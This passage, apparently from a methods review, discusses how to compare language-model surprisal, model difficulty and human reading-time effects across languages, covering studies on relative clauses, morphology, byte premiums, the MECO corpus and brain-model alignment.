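The model's English results match the human pattern well. Turk and Neu count German as a match too, but the plural noun lowered surprisal by about the same amount with either form. For Turkish, the similar values are consistent with the absence of an effect in people, but their standard errors (0.85 and 1.23) are larger than the values, so they do not rule out a substantial effect in the model.

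The Russian reversal involves nouns such as "večerinka" ("party"). After "for", the singular is "večerinki", which looks like a plural subject, while the plural is "večerinok", which doesn't. People made more errors with the singular. If the same resemblance affected the models, the value in the column for distinct forms would be positive, but it was close to zero. Turk and Neu suggest that the models rely more than people do on the surrounding syntax, which shows that "večerinki" is singular here.

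The Turkish contrast also differs from the others in which noun is ambiguous. In English, German and Russian, the ambiguous form is on the interfering noun, which stands between the subject and the verb. In the Turkish "teknisyenlerin eğitmeni" ("the technicians' instructor"), the interfering noun comes first, and the ambiguous ending is on the subject, "eğitmeni". A different result in Turkish could therefore come from the language's morphology, the order of the nouns, or which noun carries the ambiguity.

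### Three verbs in Dutch and English

A better-matched comparison uses sentences with one relative clause inside another. "The mother who the daughter who the sister found frightened greeted the grandmother" is grammatical but very hard to understand. Leaving out the second verb, "frightened", makes the sentence ungrammatical, but English readers get through it faster. German readers slow down when the verb is missing from a German sentence of this kind.

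Verbs come last in German subordinate clauses, so one explanation was that German speakers have more practice at holding several nouns in memory until the verbs arrive. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, tested this with Dutch, which has the same word order. Dutch speakers reading Dutch slowed down when the verb was missing, as Germans had. But when Dutch and German speakers read English, they slowed down at the grammatical version, like native English speakers. This counts against the memory explanation, because a well-trained memory should have helped them in English too.

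Frank and colleagues proposed that readers had learned the word patterns of each language. Three verbs in a row are rare in English and much more common in Dutch. To test this proposal, they computed surprisals from a single recurrent network trained on over 10 million Dutch and English sentences. The key word is the article after the last verb, where the sentence with the missing verb becomes ungrammatical.

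| Language | Surprisal with all three verbs | Surprisal with the second verb missing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 3.49 | 4.40 | +0.91 |
| English | 2.46 | 2.15 | −0.31 |

The network reproduced the reversal. Differences in model design can't explain this, because the same network processed both languages. The English article is less surprising than the Dutch one in both conditions, but that doesn't affect the result because the conditions are compared within each language.

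The model's surprisal doesn't fully match the reading times. English readers' slowdown at the article is probably spillover from the last verb, since an eye-tracking study had found the slowdown on the verb itself. The model's surprisal at the article can't include spillover, and the surprisal difference at the verb was in the right direction but not significant.

The Dutch and English sentences also differ in the type of relative clause they use. Dutch relative clauses of this kind can mean either "the daughter who found the sister" or "the daughter who the sister found", so Frank and colleagues added adverbs that allow only the first reading. The English sentences allow only the second, which is generally harder. They argue that this difference can't explain the reversal through memory load, because the number of nouns and verbs to connect is the same and the added adverbs should, if anything,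 make the Dutch sentences harder.

German requires a comma after the verb that closes a relative clause, so when the second verb is missing, its comma is missing too. German readers slowed down at the last verb, one word before Dutch readers could detect the problem. A study that used the Dutch measurement region for German would have started measuring too late.

### A procedure for comparing languages

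The researcher first writes out the sentence in each language and notes, word by word, which readings are still possible. A native speaker should check the notes, and a few cloze responses at each point can show whether readers have already guessed the correct reading. The region then starts at the first word that rules out the same reading in each language. That word may be a verb in fourth position in one language and a particle in seventh position in another. The usual rules for defining a region apply within each language.

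Each language also needs its own control, in which the same word appears without the ambiguity or after a context that favours the other reading. For attachment, the best design crosses the grammatical number of the nouns with that of the verb. The kind of verb should also match across languages. Kamerath and De Santo measured "was" and "were" in English but full verbs such as "gridava" in Italian, whose meanings add noise. Italian also has auxiliaries that mark number, so "che stava gridando" and "che stavano gridando" would have made a closer match.

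The study then compares the differences between conditions across languages, rather than the raw surprisals. It should test the contrast between those differences directly, which in the Dutch and English data is 0.91 − (−0.31) = 1.22. A significant effect in one language and none in the other doesn't show that the languages differ, because the second result may only mean that there were too few sentences. The direction of each effect is safer to compare than its size, because the size also depends on how well each model predicts text in its language.

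Some languages have no matching contrast, and the study should leave them out of that comparison. For *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*, Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) built a Spanish version of SyntaxGym, the collection of English test suites. They kept the NP/Z ambiguity because "Mientras ella leía sus manuscritos se volaron" misleads readers in the same way as "While she read her manuscripts flew away". They dropped the suites on reduced relatives because Spanish readers would not be misled. In English, "The girl fed the lamb" is ambiguous because "fed" can be a past tense or a participle, but Spanish uses "alimentó" for the past tense and "alimentada" for the participle.

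Another difficult Spanish sentence could have replaced the missing suite in the table, but the scores would still not have been comparable. The same is true of attachment in Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Researchers can study attachment in these languages through plausibility, and can compare the four with one another if the sentences match. To include English, they would have to use English sentences that also rely on plausibility and measure the deciding noun against its own control.

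## Comparing surprisal values and reading-time effects across languages

When a study compares conditions within each language, as the Dutch and English one did, it hardly matters whether a bit from one language's model equals a bit from another's. It matters a great deal for other claims, such as that Finnish text is less predictable than English text, that Dutch readers slow down more per bit than Hebrew readers, or that surprisal helps to predict reading times in Korean as it does in English. Each is a different comparison and requires different assumptions.

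| Comparison | What it assumes | Errors in surprisal that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | the texts have the same content, and the models are equally good | none |
| Milliseconds per bit | a bit means the same in both models, and the reading measures match | adding a constant to every value |
| Whether surprisal helps to predict reading times | a model's surprisals rise and fall with its readers' expectations | adding a constant, or multiplying every value by one |

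### Average surprisal on translated texts

Perplexity is a poor basis for comparing languages because it depends on the average surprisal per token. Suppose a sentence and its translation both have a total surprisal of 60 bits, but one tokeniser splits its version into 10 tokens and the other into 20. The averages are 6 and 3 bits, so the perplexities are 64 and 8, although the models assign the two versions the same total probability.

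Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, introduced a fairer method based on parallel text, meaning the same content in several languages. They trained one model per language on translations of the same speeches from the European Parliament, tested each on translations of the same remaining speeches, and compared the total surprisals. To allow for the length of the speeches, they divided every total by the length of the English version:

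$$\text{bits per English character} = \frac{\text{total surprisal of the text in any language}}{\text{characters in the English version} + 1}$$

The extra 1 stands for the end of the text. The choice of English is arbitrary, since using another language would rescale all the results equally. When Cotterell and colleagues divided by each language's own characters instead, French looked easier to predict than English (0.78 bits against 0.85), partly because French spelling uses more letters for the same content. With English as the common divisor, French has 0.92 bits, more than English.

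The models also had to predict the full spelling of every word. Many older models replaced rare words with a single "unknown word" symbol, which is easy to predict, so they would have made a language with many rare forms look easier than it is.

English had the lowest surprisal of the 21 languages, tied with Danish to two decimal places, and Hungarian had the highest, at 1.09 bits per English character. Surprisal tended to be higher in languages that distinguish more inflectional categories, such as cases and tenses (a rank correlation of 0.59). English has 6 by this count and Finnish has 198. When Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared, and Finnish fell from 1.05 to 0.79 bits, below English at 0.83.

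The extra bits therefore came from word endings. The endings may carry information that English leaves out, or the models may have failed to predict endings that were predictable from context. Removing the endings lowers surprisal in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish a property of Finnish from a weakness of the models.

### Why the findings on morphology conflict

A year later, largely the same group failed to reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages to the parliamentary speeches. Since parallel collections often have gaps, a language that lacks the longest sentences could look easy if one simply added up its surprisals. They therefore estimated the content of each sentence and the difficulty of each language together:

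$$y_{ij} = n_i \cdot e^{d_j} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the surprisal of sentence $i$ in language $j$, $n_i$ is the amount of information in the sentence regardless of language, $d_j$ is the language's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A language whose difficulty is 0.1 higher than another's needs about 10.5 per cent more bits for the same content.

With the new models, the correlation between difficulty and the number of inflectional categories was only about 0.1 on the parliamentary speeches. Lithuanian, which has 152 categories by the earlier count, was among the easiest languages, and German, with 38, was among the hardest. On the Bibles, the best predictor of difficulty for models that process parts of words was the number of different word forms in the training text. For models that process single characters, it was the length of the text in characters.

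Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few extreme languages produced the earlier correlation. One of them, Finnish, became much easier to predict with the newer models, which they presume were better tuned. But they also found that languages with more inflectional categories had more word forms in the parliamentary speeches (a correlation of about 0.67), so they concede that the original claim may be right. A text as short as the Bible contains few examples of each word form, and fewer still in a language with more forms. Morphology could therefore raise surprisal when the training set is small and matter much less when it is large.

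The ranking of languages also changed between character-level and subword models. A difficulty score therefore depends on both the language and the kind of model, and can't show on its own that one language is harder to predict than another.

Translation is a further source of error. Difficulty had a standard deviation of about 0.05 among the 11 German Bibles, compared with 0.076 across all 106 Bibles. A small difference between two languages with one Bible each may therefore come from the translators. Mielke and colleagues also found that translated speeches seemed easier to predict than speeches in their original language, by 0.027 on the difficulty scale. This difference practically disappeared when they trained the models on equal amounts of both, so it had come from the larger share of translated text in the earlier training data.

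### Data size measured in bytes

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, looked for the cause of a performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. In a fusional language, one ending can express several features. The "-ó" in Spanish "habló" ("he or she spoke"), for example, marks tense, person and number. Across 1,989 monolingual models covering 252 languages, perplexity was higher for agglutinative languages even when the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

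Two of the three explanations they tested were about tokenisers. One was that tokenisers cut agglutinative words in worse places, but the cuts matched morpheme boundaries more often in agglutinative languages (66 per cent of the time, against 53). The other, differences in how efficiently tokenisers used their vocabularies, explained only a small part of the gap.

The remaining explanation was the amount of training data. Computers store a Latin letter as one byte but a Khmer character as three, and languages also differ in how many characters they need to express the same content. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes it needs for some content divided by the number English needs, and it can be as high as 5. If a language has a premium of 3, then 30 megabytes of its text hold as much content as 10 megabytes of English.

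Another set of models, Goldfish, was trained on data scaled by these premiums. Their average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that the gap came from unequal amounts of data and that no type of morphology makes a language harder to learn.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute this conclusion. They list six things that a study of morphology and model performance has to control:

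- **Languages:** a study that tests several explanations should test them all on the same languages.
- **Grouping:** a label such as "agglutinative" can hide large differences between the languages in the group.
- **Tokenisation algorithm:** different algorithms cut the same words in different places.
- **Vocabulary size and data size:** with a large vocabulary and little text, a model sees many tokens too rarely to learn them.
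- **Corpus:** the texts should be of a similar kind and size in every language, and ideally translations of each other.
- **Performance measure:** the score has to mean the same thing in any two languages.

The evidence for the data-size explanation fails on several of these points. The Goldfish models had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the models that showed the gap, and the training text and set of languages also differed. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. As a cleaner test, Poelman and colleagues propose training two models per language with the same tokeniser and design, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on that number multiplied by the byte premium.

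Average perplexity was still 8 per cent higher for agglutinative languages, and a p-value of 0.077 does not show that the gap has gone. Scaling by byte premiums is worth doing because it removes an obvious inequality, but nobody has yet measured how much of the gap this scaling alone removes.

Poelman and colleagues also doubt that parallel text makes different models comparable. The Spanish sentence "Sabe jugar al ajedrez" could be translated as either "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". In their invented figures, the Spanish sentence has a perplexity of 20 and the English versions 22 and 18, so the translator's choice decides which language looks easier. Such choices are a serious problem for one sentence but partly cancel out over thousands. Mielke and colleagues measured the remaining variation in a collection with four English translations of every sentence, and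 difficulty varied between the translations with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.03. Using more sentences would not remove a bias shared by all translators into a language, or differences between tokenisers.

### Vocabulary and altered word order

Poelman and colleagues suggest replacing the two labels with a count of how many different tokens can follow each token within a word. In the parliamentary speeches, the average is 2.1 for English, 6.3 for Estonian and 7.1 for Finnish. Lithuanian, which is classed as fusional, also averages 6.3, so the labels would separate it from Estonian even though the two are almost the same on this measure. Poelman and colleagues expect perplexity to rise with the number of possible continuations, but they haven't yet tested this.

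Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*. They trained small models on reordered versions of 650,000 sentences in each of ten European languages, all from the same parliamentary corpus. For each sentence length, they drew one rearrangement and applied it to every sentence of that length. A rule for five-word sentences might turn "the robot paints the cat" into "robot the paints cat the". Because the rule is fixed, the reordered text contains hardly any more information than the original, so a rise in surprisal means that the new order is harder for the model to learn.

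Surprisal rose as the order became more irregular, while reversing the sentences made little difference. Irregular order did not raise surprisal significantly less in languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, than in languages such as English or French (p = 0.55). Vocabulary statistics predicted surprisal much better, including the share of the text made up by the most common words, the number of tokens per word, and the length of words and sentences. A regression fitted on nine languages explained between 93 and 99 per cent of the variation in the tenth language's surprisals across the different word orders.

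These percentages partly reflect the unit of measurement. Mayer Martins and colleagues averaged surprisal per token, and languages whose words split into more tokens spread the same content over more tokens. The number of tokens per word would therefore predict some of the differences between languages even if every model were equally good. Ten European languages is also a small sample for a regression with this many related predictors.

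The study suggests that vocabulary statistics may predict surprisal well because they measure morphology more finely than a two-way label or a count of categories does. That would help reconcile the earlier findings, since an effect of vocabulary size would partly be an effect of morphology.

### Surprisal and reading times in eleven languages

Wilcox and colleagues ran the main study of the other two comparisons: how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, and whether surprisal helps predict reading time. They used data from MECO, in which 29 to 54 native speakers of each language read 12 short encyclopedia articles. The languages were Dutch, English, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

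MECO comes close to parallel text, but it is unclear how close. Wilcox and colleagues say the articles are translations with the same content in every language. According to de Varda and Marelli, only five of the twelve are translations from English, and the other seven are separate texts on the same topics, matched for style, length and difficulty.

Surprisals came from three sources:

- mGPT, a single multilingual model trained on about 100 billion words;
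- one model per language, trained on all the text in a Wikipedia dataset, from 48 million tokens for Turkish to 1,966 million for English;
- one model per language, trained on about 30 million tokens each.

The single-language models all had the same design, and each had its own tokeniser with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The regressions predicted each word's reading time, averaged over readers, from the length, frequency and surprisal of that word and the two before it.

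Surprisal from mGPT significantly improved predictions of gaze duration and total time in every language. Surprisal from the single-language models improved predictions in nearly every test, and did so more reliably when the models were trained on all the available text rather than on 30 million tokens. Allowing the relation between surprisal and gaze duration to curve did not improve predictions in any language.

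With mGPT, the gain for gaze duration ranged from 0.012 to 0.040 nats per word. It was largest in Russian and Dutch and smaller in Spanish, English and Hebrew. Unequal training data doesn't obviously explain the differences, because English and Spanish had plenty of text. The models trained on 30 million tokens also gave larger gains in Italian and Russian than in Spanish and Hebrew. Wilcox and colleagues call this pattern puzzling because Spanish and Italian are closely related.

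Noise in the reading times could produce differences of this size. If the errors in a regression follow a normal distribution, the gain in log-likelihood is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\text{unexplained variance without surprisal}}{\text{unexplained variance with surprisal}}$$

Suppose that surprisal explains 40 units of variance in each of two languages. If the baseline leaves 1,000 units unexplained in the first language, the gain in predictive power is 0.020. If it leaves 500 in the second, perhaps because the averages cover more readers, the gain is 0.042. The gain is about twice as large in the second language, even though surprisal has the same effect on reading in both. A positive gain in every language is therefore much stronger evidence than a ranking of the gains.

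Each bit of a word's own surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds to its gaze duration. The increase was smallest in Hebrew and larger in Dutch, Russian, Greek and Italian. The previous word's surprisal added between 0 and 2 milliseconds per bit, and the surprisal of the word before that had no clear effect. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that people may process information at a similar rate in all languages, which is plausible, although the largest increase per bit was about twice the smallest.

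Skipping may contribute to the range. This study counts skipped words as zero milliseconds, so its average gaze durations depend on both how often people look at a word and how long they look. Readers skip short words more often, and languages differ in how many short words they have. Two groups of readers could therefore have different rates even if they respond identically to surprisal while looking at a word.

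### Perplexity and predictive power

Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether surprisal predicts reading times better in languages where mGPT has lower perplexity. The correlation was −0.19 and not significant (p = 0.6). With only eleven languages, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.5, so the data are consistent with either a strong relation or none.

mGPT's perplexities are also hard to compare across languages, even though it uses one vocabulary for all of them. De Varda and Marelli point out that a multilingual model learns to assign very little probability to large parts of its vocabulary, such as Cyrillic tokens when the text is English. The number of tokens with a realistic chance of coming next therefore differs between languages.

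This problem doesn't arise when researchers compare several models within one language, using the same vocabulary and readers. *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* (Wilcox, Meister and colleagues, 2023) reports a within-language relation between model quality and predictive power. The two results are compatible, because a better Greek model can predict Greek readers better even if perplexity doesn't indicate whether Greek or Finnish readers are more predictable.

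### Other multilingual evidence

After the dispute over multilingual BERT, de Varda and Marelli tested four left-to-right models and found that the best one depended on the reading measure. The smallest, with 564 million parameters, predicted first fixations best on average and was slightly ahead for gaze duration. The second smallest, with 1.7 billion, was best for total time.

They reported effects in standard deviations, which avoids one problem with milliseconds per bit. If a model's surprisals are all too large by the same factor, their standard deviation is too large by that factor too, so the standardised effect stays the same. But the standardised effect depends on how much surprisals and reading times vary in each language's texts, so it doesn't measure readers alone either.

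Xu, Chon and colleagues (2023), in *The Linearity of the Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times across Languages*, used eye-tracking corpora in seven languages, including Danish, Japanese and Mandarin. In some languages reading time rose faster at high surprisal than at low, but the result depended heavily on the language model used to compute surprisal. If the relation does curve upward, a single rate in milliseconds per bit is hard to interpret. A language whose test words have higher surprisals would have a steeper average slope, even if its readers follow the same curve as readers of other languages.

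The newer corpora, such as the three for Chinese, OneStop for English and TURead for Turkish, are mostly useful for comparing whether surprisal helps predict reading times in different languages. OneStop and TURead have far more participants per language than MECO, but their texts are not translations of each other, so comparing them directly would mix differences between languages with differences in topic and style.

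### A false difference in milliseconds per bit

Suppose that readers of languages A and B both slow down by 3 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal, calculated from their own expectations. The language model for A matches its readers' expectations exactly, but the model for B gives surprisals 1.5 times too large.

| Readers' surprisal | Slowdown in both languages | Model A's surprisal | Model B's surprisal |
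|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 6 ms | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 bits | 12 ms | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| 8 bits | 24 ms | 8 bits | 12 bits |
| **Estimated rate** | | **3 ms per bit** | **2 ms per bit** |

A researcher would conclude that readers of language B respond less to unexpected words, even though the slowdowns are identical in both languages. The researcher couldn't detect this mistake from predictive power, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the surprisals.

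If model B instead added 2 bits to every word's surprisal, its average surprisal would be too high, but the estimated rate would still be 3 milliseconds per bit. Random errors lower the estimated rate. Suppose the readers' surprisals have a variance of 16 across words and the model adds unrelated errors with a variance of 8. In a simple regression, the estimated rate falls to 3 × 16/(16 + 8), or 2 milliseconds per bit, the same false value as before. This time predictive power also falls, so a low rate together with a poor fit may point to a poor model.

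A real model can't multiply the surprisal of every possible word by 1.5, because its probabilities have to add up to one. It can come close for the words that occur in a text by giving too much probability to words that don't. Checking the model against held-out text can reveal this. In the example, words that model B gives a probability of 1/64 would occur about one time in 16, if readers' expectations match the language. The check can't detect an error when the model's probabilities match the text but not readers' expectations.

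Real models do differ in this way. Smith and Levy's rate for English was 3.75 milliseconds per bit, which is within the range from the eleven languages. But they used an n-gram model, and Wilcox and colleagues note that such models generally give higher surprisals than large neural ones. The agreement may therefore be partly a coincidence.

### Training data that looks like a difference between languages

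A model is usually less accurate in a language it was trained on less, and researchers who use only one model can mistake the lower accuracy for a property of the language. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, show how this can happen. They used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). They predicted the activity in each person's language areas from the internal states of seven language models that processed the same text.

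LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B are the same size and have nearly the same design. About 90 per cent of LLaMA-2's training text was English, while an estimated 55 per cent of Baichuan2's was Chinese. XLM-R is a multilingual masked model. Each score in the table is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the scans allows.

| Model | English | Chinese | French |
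|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Whether a language model describes English or Chinese speakers' brain activity better depends on the model. LLaMA-2 does better for English speakers, Baichuan2 does better for Chinese speakers, and XLM-R shows almost no difference.

The title overstates the case against language type. Scores were also lower for languages whose grammar differed more from that of the model's main training language, even after Guo and colleagues controlled for each language's share of the training data. They treat this effect as provisional because three languages provide very few grammatical distances to compare. The recordings for each language also came from a different institution, so differences between sites could affect the scores.

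The study measured brain activity and the models' internal states, not reading times and surprisal, so it doesn't show how large the same problem is for reading. The problem is likely to occur there too, since the models predicted brain activity better in languages where their perplexity was lower (a correlation of −0.62).

Tokenisation may explain part of another apparent difference between languages. The layer of XLM-R that best predicted brain activity was about two layers deeper for Chinese than for English, but XLM-R's tokeniser splits Chinese words into 2.4 tokens on average and English words into 1.4. Controlling for tokens per word removed about 60 per cent of the shift. Guo and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on the effect of tokenisation, because words with more tokens may also carry more information.

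### A procedure for a defensible comparison

The researcher should first decide which of the three comparisons the claim requires. To show that surprisal matters in both Turkish and English, it is enough to show that it improves predictions of held-out reading times in each language. Showing that Turkish readers slow down less per bit of surprisal than English readers requires much stricter controls.

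Comparisons of average surprisal or of rates should use translations of the same texts, preferably checked by people who know both languages. Researchers using MECO could repeat their analysis on only the five translated articles. If a difference between languages appears only in the other seven, it more likely comes from the texts than from the languages.

The training data should also match in content, which equal token counts don't ensure because a token covers different amounts of content in different languages. Parallel text gives the best match, but parallel collections are small. The shared part of the Bible collection has about 26,000 verses, so models trained on it may be too weak to resemble a reader. The alternative is to train on non-parallel text of the same kind in each language, with the amounts scaled by byte premium. The tokenisers should use the same algorithm and vocabulary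 size and be trained on similarly matched text.

Even then, the models may not be equally good in every language. A study should use several models per language, such as one multilingual model and two or three designs trained separately for each language. Suppose three Turkish models give rates of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 milliseconds per bit and the corresponding English models give 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3. The English rate is higher with every design, but the gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 are much smaller than the spread within either language. A modest flaw shared by the Turkish models could explain the gaps.

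Contrasts within a language avoid part of the problem. If model B's surprisals are 1.5 times too large, the difference between its surprisals for a garden-path sentence and the control is also 1.5 times too large. A difference of 4 bits in readers' own surprisals becomes 6 bits in model B's. At model B's rate of 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted slowdown is 12 milliseconds, the same as for 4 bits at 3 milliseconds per bit. The error cancels as long as it is the same in these sentences as in those used to estimate the rate. A study can therefore run the conversion test separately in each language and then compare how far the predictions fall short.

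The final analysis should put all the languages into one regression, with language as a grouping factor. For a word in language $j$, the model is

$$y = (a + a_j) + (k + k_j)\,s + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

The average rate across languages is $k$, and $k_j$ is how far language $j$ departs from it. Controls such as word length can also have a different effect in each language. The regression estimates how much the rates vary across languages and pulls the estimates for languages with noisy data towards the average, so a small sample is less likely to produce an extreme rate. Wilcox and colleagues ran a combined analysis like this, and surprisal improved its predictions with every set of language models.

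The sample size for testing whether a feature such as agglutination changes the rate is the number of languages, not the number of words or readers. Guo and colleagues got a p-value below 0.005 for the effect of grammatical distance with an ordinary regression, but it rose to 0.031 when they resampled whole languages, and even that result rests on only three languages. Related languages are also not independent, and seven of the eleven languages in the reading study are Indo-European. Each of the other four is the only member of its family in the sample. If Turkish readers had an unusually low rate, more Turkish sentences could make the estimate more precise, but only data from other agglutinative languages could show whether agglutination was the reason.
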